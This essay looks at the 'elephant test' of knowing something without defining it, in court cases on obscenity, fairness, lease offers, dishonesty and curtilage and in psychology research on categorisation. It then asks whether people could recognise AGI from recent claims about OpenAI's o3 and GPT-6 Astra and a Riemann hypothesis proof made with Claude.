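# The elephant test: "I know it when I see it" and the problem of defining AGI

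## What is the elephant test, and how have judges used it?

The elephant test is a way of deciding what something is by recognising it, without a stated definition. People who rely on it admit that they cannot define an elephant but insist that they would never mistake one. The name comes from the English courts, where judges have used the comparison when discussing fairness, dishonesty, low offers for a lease and the land around a building. The similar American phrase, "I know it when I see it", comes from a 1964 case about a French film.

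People now apply the same idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. No definition of AGI is generally accepted, so those who believe it has arrived, or that its arrival will be obvious, often argue that people can recognize it without one.

The alternative to recognition is a criterion, a condition written down in advance that decides whether something counts. Competent judges agree about clear cases but disagree about borderline ones, so a criterion is more necessary in borderline cases. Court judgments illustrate this difference well because judges have to give reasons and litigants keep bringing borderline cases.

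### A cinema in Ohio

Nico Jacobellis managed the Heights Art Theatre in Cleveland Heights, Ohio, where he showed Louis Malle's film *The Lovers*. An Ohio court convicted him of possessing and exhibiting an obscene film and fined him $500 on one count and $2,000 on the other. Two higher state courts upheld the conviction. In June 1964 the US Supreme Court reversed it in *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, by six votes to three, holding that the First Amendment protected the film. The six justices in the majority disagreed on the reasons and produced four opinions, none supported by more than two of them.

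Justice Potter Stewart wrote one of the four opinions, a short paragraph reprinted on UMKC law school's teaching page *Regulation of Obscenity*. He said the Court had earlier tried "to define what may be indefinable". He concluded that the Constitution allowed criminal punishment in this area only for hard-core pornography. He declined to define that term and doubted that he ever could, but he wrote that he knew it when he saw it and that this film "is not that".

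Stewart wrote about "hard-core pornography", though people quote his phrase as a test for obscenity, and UMKC's introduction presents it as a summary of how hard obscenity is to define. Obscenity was the contested legal category. He replaced it with a narrower, more extreme one, whose members are presumably easier to recognize. He also used the phrase to clear a film, which is much easier than condemning one, because a person can be quite sure that *The Lovers* is not hard-core pornography without any idea of where hard-core pornography begins.

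The elephant came from English judges, and Justice Stewart's "I know it when I see it" opinion doesn't mention one. MTSU's *Jacobellis v. Ohio* records that Stewart later complained that the phrase might become his epitaph. In 1973 the Supreme Court adopted a written test for obscenity.

### Fairness, and an offer of £100

In *Maxwell v Department of Trade* (1974), Maxwell complained that company inspectors had followed an unfair procedure in making findings against him. According to Swarbrick's case index *Natural Justice* (2018), the inspectors heard witnesses in private and told people facing criticism the main points of the evidence, without providing a transcript or allowing cross-examination. The Court of Appeal held that the inspectors did not have to show anyone their draft findings. Lord Denning reasoned that people would contest every tentative criticism and the inquiry would turn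 into "a series of minor trials".

Lord Justice Lawton said that fairness, like an elephant, is not easy to define, but in practice has "the elephantine quality of being easy to recognise". The wording in circulation differs from his. Inner Temple Library (2015) repeats a blogger's version, in which procedural fairness "is a bit like an elephant" and you know a fair procedure when you see one. The case itself casts some doubt on Lawton's claim, because two experienced judges disagreed about the same procedure. An earlier judge, Forbes, had thought that fairness obliged the inspectors to put their provisional conclusions to the witness, and Denning thought it did not.

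By 1998 Lord Justice Stuart-Smith could call the elephant test "well known". He did so in a dispute over a London flat, which Estates Gazette's *Cadogan and another v Morris* reports in full. The tenant, Hugh Morris, held a lease that was due to run out in December 1994. An Act of 1993 gave tenants in his position the right to buy a new one, here for 90 years at a peppercorn (that is, nominal) rent. To claim it, a tenant had to serve a notice specifying the premium "which the tenant proposes to pay". Morris proposed £100. A realistic figure lay somewhere between £100,000 and £300,000. (The online summary *Cadogan Estates Limited v Morris* (2022) has him buying the freehold. He was buying a lease.)

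The £100 offer could be judged without the elephant test. Morris had put the figure in as a formality, on professional advice, and did not claim otherwise. Stuart-Smith held the notice invalid because the Act required the sum that the tenant proposed to pay, and Morris had deliberately named a sum that he did not propose to pay. The requirement mattered because a landlord who missed the deadline for replying, which could be as little as two months away, might have to grant the lease on the tenant's terms. The offer also determined the tenant's deposit, which was 10% of the proposed premium or £250, whichever was greater. Morris therefore owed only £250, when an offer of £200,000 would have required a deposit of £20,000.

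Morris's counsel asked how a court should treat a future tenant who offered £50,000 while knowing that he might end up paying £200,000. That question had persuaded the judge below to let Morris's £100 offer stand. Stuart-Smith replied with the elephant test. He said landlords and county court judges ought to be able to recognise a realistic offer, and that "a brief inquiry" should be enough, but he declined to set a threshold. The elephant test therefore entered the law of leases as an answer to borderline cases, although the case before Stuart-Smith was clear.

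Borderline cases did arise, and Souter and Clark collect them in *The elephant test in the post-Dolphin Square world*. The table leaves out two disputes that judges settled on other grounds, and the percentages are calculated from Souter and Clark's figures.

| Case | Tenant's offer | Value in evidence | Offer as a share of value | Valid notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cadogan v Morris* (1998) | £100 | £100,000–£300,000 | 0.1% or less | No |
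| *Daejan v Bellringer* (2002) | £12,000 | at least £60,000 | 20% or less | No |
| *Mount Cook v Rosen* (2003) | £100,000 | £229,000–£290,000 | 34–44% | No |
| *Dolphin Square* (2014) | £111m | £109m–£185m | 60–102% | Yes |

The judges' reasoning does not support a fixed threshold, although the last two columns seem to show one somewhere between 44% and 60%. In *Mount Cook*, the tenant had simply halved the £200,000 his valuer advised, and the county court judge held that a realistic proposal needed valuation evidence behind it. Two years later, the Court of Appeal disapproved of that ruling, in remarks unnecessary to its decision, and said the question was whether the tenants had made their offer in good faith. The judge in *Dolphin Square* heard four expert valuers, decided their evidence was not relevant, and asked whether the figure was "a genuine opening offer".

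The courts had thus shifted their focus from the size of the offer towards its sincerity. Souter and Clark object that it is difficult for a court to tell a genuine opening offer from a nominal one if it does not know what the property is worth. The hypothetical tenant who offers £50,000, a quarter of the likely price, would probably have lost before the judge in *Mount Cook* but might well have won in 2014. Each of these judges could presumably recognise an acceptable offer, but they did not all use the same criteria.

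### Whose recognition counts

The Supreme Court took up the elephant test in 2017, in a case about Ivey, a professional gambler who had won about £7.7 million at Punto Banco, a card game of pure chance. The backs of the casino's cards were very slightly asymmetrical. Ivey's companion, feigning superstition, persuaded the croupier to rotate the 7s, 8s and 9s one way and the rest the other. After the same cards had gone through a shuffling machine, Ivey could tell whether the next card was a 7, 8 or 9. This turned a house advantage of a little over 1% into a player's advantage of about 6.5%. The casino refused to pay. The trial judge accepted that Ivey sincerely believed he had not cheated. On appeal, Ivey's counsel argued that cheating requires dishonesty, and that a man who sincerely believes he is not cheating is not dishonest.

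Hughes (2017), in *Ivey v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd t/a Crockfords*, replied for a unanimous court that bringing in dishonesty would make nothing clearer, because dishonesty is itself an elephant, known "more by recognition when encountered than by definition". He said judges should leave it to the jury. He cited the law reform committee behind the Theft Act 1968, which had called dishonesty "something which laymen can easily recognise when they see it". He granted that there was room for debate "at the fringes", but thought that juries had generally coped with matters as different as sophisticated banking and the removal of golf balls at night from the bottom of a lake. He offered these as illustrations, and had no figures on how often two juries would reach the same verdict on the same facts.

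Hughes would not define dishonesty, but he was strict about whose standards should be used to recognise it. Under a rule dating from 1982, a jury could convict only if the defendant must have realised that ordinary honest people would call his conduct dishonest. Hughes pointed out that the more warped a defendant's standards were, the better his chance of acquittal. Maitland Chambers' *Ivey v Genting Casinos (T/A Crockfords Club)* (2017) summarises the test that replaced this rule. The jury or judge first establishes what the person actually knew or believed about the facts, and then applies the standards of ordinary decent people to his conduct. The court accepted that Ivey did not think he had cheated, but still ruled against him.

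### Recognition with instructions

"Curtilage" is an old word for the land that belongs with a building, such as a cottage's garden. The operator of Blackbushe Airport in Hampshire wanted 115 acres of airfield taken off the register of common land. Under the provision it relied on, that land had to lie within the curtilage of a building. The building was a two-storey terminal with a footprint of about 360 square metres, and the land was nearly 1,300 times as large. A government inspector still found for the airport, but the High Court quashed the decision, and the Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court.

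In *Blackbushe Airport Ltd v Hampshire County Council*, Lady Justice Andrews (2021) wrote that some words are like an elephant, and that "curtilage" is one of them. She added that, just as anyone can tell at once that a giraffe is not an elephant, it is probably far easier to see that something lies outside a curtilage than to say how far the curtilage extends. Stewart had relied on recognition in the same way in 1964, when he decided that a film was not hard-core pornography without defining the term.

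Andrews also applied the test from *Methuen-Campbell v Walters*, a 1979 case about a paddock let with a smaller house and garden. Land falls within the curtilage of a building only if it is so intimately associated with the building that it forms "part and parcel" of it. The inspector had instead asked whether the airfield was part and parcel *with* the terminal, as pieces of one working unit. The change of preposition decided the case, because a runway and a terminal do belong to one working unit, and so the inspector had identified the curtilage of an airport when the statute concerned the curtilage of a building. His approach would also have included all 365 acres in operation when the terminal was built in 1953. Andrews compared this with ordinary usage, in which "Keeper's Cottage" naturally includes the cottage garden, but nobody who mentions the terminal building means the whole airport.

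A year later another inspector made the opposite mistake. According to HCR Law's *Defining curtilage* (2022), Herbert Hiley wanted to build a workshop and storage building at a business park in Lincolnshire and applied for a certificate that the work would be lawful. The site was a field next to the park's existing buildings. If it fell within their curtilage, planning law already permitted the work. The inspector decided that it did not. Hiley went to the High Court, and Knowles (2022) quashed the decision in *Hiley v Secretary of State for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities*.

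The inspector applied the word "curtilage" without first getting its legal meaning right, although he had cited the leading case, *Methuen-Campbell*. According to *Seeing the elephant*, an account by Landmark Chambers, the barristers' chambers that represented Hiley, the judge accepted that the inspector had misdirected himself on a number of issues. The government's lawyers had called the challenge "excessive legalism", in effect asking the court to trust the inspector because he had looked. Knowles instead endorsed 13 propositions about curtilage that Hiley's barrister had drawn from *Blackbushe*, even though people are supposed to know a curtilage on sight. The ruling meant that the inspector's answer could not stand, even if it happened to be right, but it did not make the field part of the curtilage.

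### The duck is a different animal

In 2015 Mr Justice Mostyn had to decide whether a care arrangement deprived a vulnerable person of liberty. The Supreme Court had set the criterion the year before: whether the person was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. Mostyn thought that applying it would still rely on what he called the "I know it when I see it" technique. The legal blogger ObiterJ reproduces the passage, in which Mostyn cites Stewart's phrase, Stuart-Smith's elephant test and the duck test. Mostyn also noted that local authorities faced heavy damages if they guessed wrong, so they had to bring every case to court, however borderline.

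The duck test differs from the elephant test because it identifies a thing by a list of features. The saying, usually credited to the poet James Whitcomb Riley, is that a bird which walks, swims and quacks like a duck is a duck. In 1946 an American union official used it against a man he admitted he could not prove was a communist, and one of the features he listed for his duck was that it "associates with ducks". Someone who had never seen a duck could apply the test by using the list. An opponent could dispute an item on it, or object that a good decoy would have every feature. The elephant test has no list, so when two people disagree about whether something is an elephant, neither can point to a feature the other has missed.

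## Can people reliably recognise what they cannot define?

People often recognise things they cannot define. A small child can tell a dog from a cat without knowing how. It is harder to say whether two people looking at the same thing will agree, and whether they will be right. How reliable their judgements are depends on what they are looking at and on whether they ever find out that they were wrong.

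### The Socratic fallacy

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates is about to stand trial for impiety when he meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer and is sure that doing so is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is, and Euthyphro gives the prosecution of his father as an example. Socrates objects that he wanted the one feature that makes all pious acts pious.

In 1966 the British philosopher Peter Geach called this way of arguing the Socratic fallacy. According to Wolfsdorf's *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, Geach found two assumptions in it. The first is that a person who knows they are applying a term correctly must be able to give a general criterion for it. The second is that examples are no use for finding out what the term means. Geach rejected both, pointing out that we know "heaps of things" without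 being able to define the words we use for them, and that formal definition is only one way of explaining a word.

Geach had heard a philosopher refuse to accept that a proper name is a word until somebody rigorously defined "word". He also imagined someone saying that machines are not even alive, let alone able to think, and being told to define "alive". He considered both demands fallacious. The example about names is better, because nobody has much at stake in whether "Socrates" is a word. People were already arguing in 1966 about whether machines could think, and someone who asks for a definition during an argument may just want to know what the argument is about.

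Geach owed a good deal to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had explained how a word could work well without a definition. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall has neither. Chess takes far more skill than ring-a-ring-a-roses. Wittgenstein concluded that games share no single feature, only overlapping likenesses. He called these family resemblances, because in a family some members have the same nose and others the same walk. We teach the word by describing a few games and adding that these "and similar things" are games. If he was right, a person who fails to define "game" is not ignorant of anything, because the common feature does not exist.

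The legal scholar Paul Gewirtz made a similar case for judges in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1996. He defended Justice Stewart's candour about hard-core pornography and argued that intuition has a proper place in judging. He thought Stewart's phrase shocks people only because they don't expect such language in a Supreme Court opinion. Oldfather, who also writes about judging, counts Stewart and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes among the judges who hold that words cannot always capture the ideas in law. If these judges are right, a judge who always gives a tidy reason may sometimes be leaving out what actually decided the case.

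The usual reply to Geach is that Socrates asks for a definition where people already disagree. Euthyphro's relatives think it impious for a son to prosecute his father. Socrates remarks that people can settle a disagreement about number by counting and one about weight by using a scale, but disagreements about what is just or good tend to make them enemies. He wants a definition of piety that would settle disputes as a scale does. Wittgenstein left room for this, since he thought people could draw a sharp boundary around a word when they had a special purpose for doing so, which courts usually have.

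*Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* offers another defence of Socrates. For Plato, anyone who claims to know something must be able to explain it. Examples can help people find a definition, but until they have one they cannot *know* that the examples are genuine. This standard is much stricter than the everyday one, by which Geach is surely right that Euthyphro could pick out plenty of pious acts without defining piety. But Euthyphro's confidence that prosecuting his father is pious gives his relatives, who disagree, no reason to change their minds.

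### Are bookends furniture?

Geach and Wittgenstein chose examples that they expected readers to accept, whereas the psychologists McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) looked for examples that people would not accept. In *Natural categories*, they gave 30 Princeton undergraduates 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first belonged to the category named by the second. The candidates for "science" ranged from chemistry to advertising. The students answered the same questions again a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category.

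The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends, and many of them changed their own answers about items of this kind. Verheyen, White and Égré report in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (2019) that, across the whole list, 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed between the two sessions. In a 2006 replication, the figures were 19% and 10%. These averages include many easy items, so they understate the disagreement over the hard ones. On some items the minority reached 47%.

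The hard items do not form a separate group that people could set aside while trusting recognition everywhere else. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, plotted McCloskey and Glucksberg's results for 482 items and found that the share of students who answered yes rises with typicality along a smooth S-shaped curve (the cumulative normal distribution). The share is near zero for items like the cucumber and near one for items like the chair, with a gradual rise between them. Hampton compares this with the notes on a piano. Everyone calls the top notes high and nobody calls the bottom ones high, but no key marks the point where listeners begin to disagree. Advice to trust recognition "in clear cases" therefore needs a way to tell which cases are clear. One person's feeling that a case is obvious is not enough, and the safest course is to ask several people separately.

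When people change their own answers, it is perhaps more awkward for the elephant test than when they disagree with each other, because someone who knows an elephant on sight should still know it next month. Verheyen and his co-authors tested 60 students in Leuven twice on 132 items. For ordinary categories (fish, sports and tools), the students changed 16% of their answers. The researchers had chosen mostly borderline items, so this figure is not an estimate of how often people change their minds in general. Only eight items drew perfectly consistent answers, and all eight were clear members of their category, such as goldfish, tennis and hammer.

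A student's answers could change between the two sessions for two reasons. The student might think of sports as competitions in the first session, and so include chess, but as physical exercise in the second. Or the student might think of exercise both times but require more of it in the second session, so that hiking no longer counts. Verheyen and colleagues separated these possibilities with a statistical model that gives each item a score on a criterion and each person a threshold. The probability that a person says an item belongs to the category depends on the difference between the score and the threshold, and is one half when they are equal. The model also sorts people into two groups, with different item scores in each, to represent two different criteria for the same word.

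Seventy-three percent of the students switched groups in at least one of the six categories tested. Switching was much less common within a single category. Among students who changed at least one answer in the category, 17% switched groups for fish and 28% for tools. So a change of criterion accounts for part of the inconsistency, and shifting thresholds or noise probably account for more. A student with no written criterion would have had trouble noticing these changes.

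None of these students made a mistake in the ordinary sense, because no discovery about bookends could show which of them was right. In other areas people do find out who was right, so researchers can ask how accurate recognition is as well as how consistent.

### Nurses and stock pickers

Daniel Kahneman built his career on experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions were remarkably good. They set out to write about their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On this view, a cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory.

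Two conditions follow from this. The environment has to be regular enough that the cues predict the outcomes, even if nobody can name the cues. The person also has to have had enough practice to learn them, with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how, the nurses at first could not say. The researchers then asked them about particular incidents and compiled a list of cues from their answers, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers turned into a training programme for new staff.

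The nurses are among the best evidence for the elephant test, because they had the skill before the list existed. But without a blood test, no one could have confirmed that they were right. The nurses could not define what they were recognising in terms of what they saw at the cot, while the laboratory had a good criterion for infection and applied it a little later.

Stock picking does not meet the first condition. If public information reliably predicted that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Practice cannot teach cues that do not exist, though some stock pickers will do well by chance and conclude that they are skilled. Kahneman and Klein add that a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially but bad at judging whether its shares are underpriced. The analyst and the clients may both fail to notice that the skill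 does not extend to share prices.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

Feeling certain of an intuition is not a reliable sign that it is right. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he could foresee how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were practically worthless, but the feeling persisted. Someone who says "I know it when I see it" is reporting that same feeling, and listeners need to know something about the speaker's track record before they give it much weight.

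Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found expertise among livestock judges and poor performance among court judges. Classifying whole professions this way is crude, since most are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Still, obscenity looks like an especially bad subject for judicial intuition, because a justice who wrongly decides that a film is hard-core pornography will learn only that some colleagues disagree, whereas a nurse who misses an infection will usually find out within days.

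### The justices go to the cinema

The Court already had a definition of obscenity when Stewart wrote his phrase in 1964, although the phrase gives the impression that it had none. Under *Roth v. United States* (1957), material was obscene if the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that its dominant theme appealed to "prurient" (roughly, lustful) interest. The justices could not agree on how to apply this test. In 1966 several of them added a requirement that the material be utterly without redeeming social value, but that version did not win a majority.

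Stewart supplied a description that year, in a case about the publisher Ralph Ginzburg. The majority upheld Ginzburg's conviction, partly because of how he had advertised his publications. The U.S. Supreme Court held that, in a close case, evidence that a seller was exploiting an interest in titillation could support a finding that the material was obscene. English judges later did something similar with lease offers, when they began to consider the tenant's sincerity as well as the sum. In both countries, judges facing borderline cases shifted their attention from the thing itself to the person behind it.

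In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ginzburg v. United States*, Stewart recalled that two years earlier he had referred to hard-core pornography "without trying further to define it". To prevent misunderstanding, he added a footnote with a description borrowed from the government's brief. It covers photographs and films that graphically show sexual acts with no pretence of artistic value, and comic strips and booklets of the same sort. This description gave booksellers more guidance than "I know it when I see it", but it is closer to a set of examples than to a criterion, and a reader still has to recognise a pretence of artistic value.

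The following year the Court voted seven to two to reverse the conviction of Robert Redrup, a Times Square newsstand clerk who had sold two paperbacks, *Lust Pool* and *Shame Agent*, to a plainclothes policeman. The unsigned opinion in *Redrup v. New York* (1967) listed the justices' various standards and concluded that the conviction could not stand under any of them. It was a clear case, in which people with different criteria could agree on the verdict.

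The Court then made this routine. Each justice applied his own standard, and if at least five of them thought the material was not obscene, the Court reversed the conviction without explaining why. Its entire ruling in *Hoyt et al. v. Minnesota* (1970) was one sentence, in which it accepted the case, reversed the judgment and cited *Redrup*. Three justices dissented because they thought the Constitution did not necessarily impose a uniform national standard. In *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973), Justice William Brennan counted at least 31 cases that the Court had decided this way.

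The justices watched the films together in a conference room at the Court. Hugo Black and William Douglas stayed away because they thought the First Amendment protected every film. John Harlan came, but his eyesight was failing. He sat close to the screen and often had a clerk or another justice tell him what was happening, so he was judging at least partly from a description.

The 31 cases show that a panel can issue verdicts for six years without giving a reason that anyone else can use. They are weak evidence about recognition, because some of the justices were applying written standards, and Black and Douglas did not need to recognise anything. The cases also don't show how often any two justices agreed about the same film.

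### Three objections from the law

The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* notes that Brennan had written both the *Roth* opinion and the leading opinion in the 1966 case that revised it. He therefore had more reason than most to defend the Court's record, but by 1973 he no longer supported prosecuting obscenity among consenting adults. He wrote that no other part of the First Amendment had taken up so much of the Court's time in recent years and remained so resistant to "stable and manageable standards".

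Brennan's main complaint was about fair warning. A bookseller needs to know before selling a book whether the sale is a crime, but under the Court's practice, Brennan observed, nobody could be certain that something was obscene until five justices had said so. This is a powerful objection to relying on recognition in criminal law, but a much weaker one where nobody is being punished, as when a nurse senses that a patient has an infection.

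Recognition without a criterion can also be arbitrary, because the result may depend on who is judging. The Princeton students suggest that it may even change from one month to the next. Such decisions are hard to review on appeal as well. In the English dispute over a Lincolnshire field, the High Court could quash the inspector's decision because he had written down his reasons and the judge could find a legal mistake in them. If he had written only that he knew a curtilage when he saw one, the judge would have had no reasoning to check.

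### Does a written test do better?

In June 1973, on the same day as *Paris Adult Theatre*, the Court announced a new test by five votes to four. Marvin Miller ran a mail-order business in California and had sent out explicit brochures advertising his books and films. Five of them reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the owner opened the envelope with his mother. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California*, a work is obscene only if it meets all of these conditions:

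1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest.
2. The work depicts, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The requirement that state law define the conduct helps booksellers, who can look up the list and know that a book depicting none of it is safe. Jurors must still decide most of the rest by recognition. "Patently offensive" means, more or less, that they can see that the material is offensive. Under "community standards", they must judge by their community's reactions, but they have to work out what those reactions would be. Few jurors have surveyed their neighbours, so many presumably rely on their own reactions.

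The Court also allowed juries to use the standards of their own community instead of a national one. Chief Justice Burger thought it unrealistic to expect people in Maine or Mississippi to accept what people in Las Vegas would tolerate. On this view, verdicts are meant to differ from place to place, so the differences are not arbitrary. That is a fair answer if each community has a standard and its jurors know it. But a distributor who sells the same film across the country still has to guess every community's standard in advance.

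Burger's majority relied on independent review by appeal courts to catch bad verdicts, and within a year the Court carried out such a review itself. A Georgia jury had convicted a cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream Hollywood film with Jack Nicholson. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the justices watched the film and unanimously reversed the conviction. This looks a lot like what Stewart had done with *The Lovers* ten years earlier, but the *Miller* test now let the Court give a reason that another court could check against another film. Its opinion noted that the camera stays off the actors' bodies during the sex scenes, so the film did not show the kind of conduct the test covered. *Miller* therefore improved review, but it only partly improved fair warning and mostly moved the problem of arbitrariness from the justices to the jurors.

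Stewart did not support it. *Potter Stewart and "I Know It When I See It"*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that people who quote his phrase tend to forget that he joined Brennan's dissent nine years later. He joined Brennan again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gay Times, Inc. v. Louisiana* (1973), another case about sexually explicit films.

Stewart may have come to doubt that he could recognise hard-core pornography, but the dissent does not depend on that. A judge can be confident in his own judgement and still think it wrong to imprison a bookseller who cannot predict it. Brennan and Stewart would also still have let states keep sexual material from children and unwilling adults, so somebody would still have had to recognise which material that was.

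## Would people know AGI when they saw it?

Several prominent people say they have already seen AGI. On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and use other tools while it worked through a problem. The economist Tyler Cowen declared it AGI the same day in a Marginal Revolution post, *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* He told readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) as "blah blah blah". He wrote that maybe AGI was like porn, in that he knew it when he saw it, and that he had now seen it.

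Cowen's question about expectations is fair, because people do tend to raise their standard for AGI once a machine has met it. But only Cowen can check what he expected, and a reader who expected more will answer differently. Cowen also used Stewart's phrase to count o3 as AGI, whereas Stewart had used it only to rule a film out. People who recognize an elephant on sight have usually seen one before, at least in a picture, but Cowen had no agreed example of AGI to compare o3 with.

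In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, telling reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold. OpenAI's charter, however, defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

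In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". If AGI is whatever most people would call AGI, an opinion poll could settle whether it has arrived, but he did not cite one.

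*Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the same announcement from Huang in March, and according to TechSpot (2026) his evidence then was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. If AGI had arrived by March, Astra cannot have brought it in September. OpenAI had also trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Fortune (2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly did, which is a reason to want better evidence than his word, though the incentive doesn't make him wrong.

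Journalists have made similar announcements since. In late November, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) introduced a run of new results with the words "the threshold has clearly been crossed", without specifying which threshold.

### Why the sightings did not persuade everyone

Marcus replied to Cowen in April 2025 with *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*. He complained that Cowen had skipped the existing definitions of AGI, including those of the people who coined the term. The classic definition is roughly that AGI can do anything cognitive that a human can. He also said Cowen never explained why o3 qualified as AGI when earlier models had not.

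Geach would have had some sympathy with Cowen on the first point, since people can apply a word correctly without defining it. The second is harder to dismiss, because someone who can recognise AGI should be able to tell o3's unlabelled answers from its predecessors', and sort them the same way a month later, but Cowen did not report trying this.

Marcus also pointed to some of o3's mistakes. One sceptic had found that it got only about 87% of a set of additions right. That counts against o3 being AGI only if AGI has to be reliable at easy tasks, because a pocket calculator would have scored 100% and nobody thinks a calculator is AGI.

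In 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argued instead that the missing definition was irrelevant. If AGI were as momentous as its promoters believe, everyone would notice its arrival, as everyone notices a nuclear explosion. Yet some observers saw o3 as a step change and others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that they disagreed because they were picturing different tasks. o3 did a decent job of comparison shopping, where mistakes do little harm, but nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel.

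Their argument is stronger against AGI as a milestone than against AGI as a property a system might have. Some people are adults, even though nobody can name the day on which a child becomes one.

o3 is now an old model, and the examples from 2025 are out of date. Brockman, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), said that Astra could fill out forms and navigate web pages, often at superhuman speed. If observers had disagreed about o3 only because it was not good enough, one would expect Astra to have brought them closer together. It did not do so in any obvious way. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there were not trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said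 that nobody had a stable enough definition to judge by.

Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found an even wider range of views that month. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with language models, and he and Peter Norvig had announced its arrival in 2023. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. He meant this as a reservation, though it sounds more like an endorsement if the standard for AGI is matching human beings.

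All of these people spoke before the year's largest result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

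Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who said that people had named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other result, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This gave people a criterion, so they didn't have to rely on recognition to see that AI had met it. But the criterion was for danger, and a person could accept that AI has met it without calling Claude AGI.

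### Does the argument mean that AGI is close?

Those who think AGI is here, or nearly here, can compare this disagreement to one among friends travelling to New York from far away. The friends agree on the destination when they buy their plane tickets, but as they get nearer they argue about whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and which theatre. They are arguing because they have almost arrived, and it would be odd to conclude that New York does not exist. In the same way, on this view, "AGI" was a good enough word when the best programs could do little except play chess, and it has become hard to use because AI has reached the area the word vaguely referred to.

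This is a good account of how a word can work at a distance and fail close up. It is much weaker as evidence that AGI is close, because the travellers know they are close from their map and would know it even if they never argued. Christians disagree about what the Second Coming will look like, but few of them conclude from this that it is under way. The disagreement over AI is also old. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) mentions a survey from two decades ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, when no machine was close to AGI.

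A better test is whether people who refuse to call Astra AGI would still agree that AI has been getting closer to it. Many would. Marcus himself co-wrote a 2025 paper in which GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.

There is very little agreement on how far away AGI is. Agüera y Arcas puts its arrival in 2023 or earlier. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, gave a median date of 2050. The panel answered before Astra came out and might now give an earlier date, but a 27-year gap is hard to explain as a disagreement about where to look for AGI.

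Aguilera Briones suggests that people disagree because they are measuring different things. The paper tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against rival families of definition. The claim held under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on tests of human mental abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, from sources published in 2024 and 2025, so another scorer or a newer model might change some of these results. They still show how two people can agree on every fact about a system and disagree about whether it is AGI.

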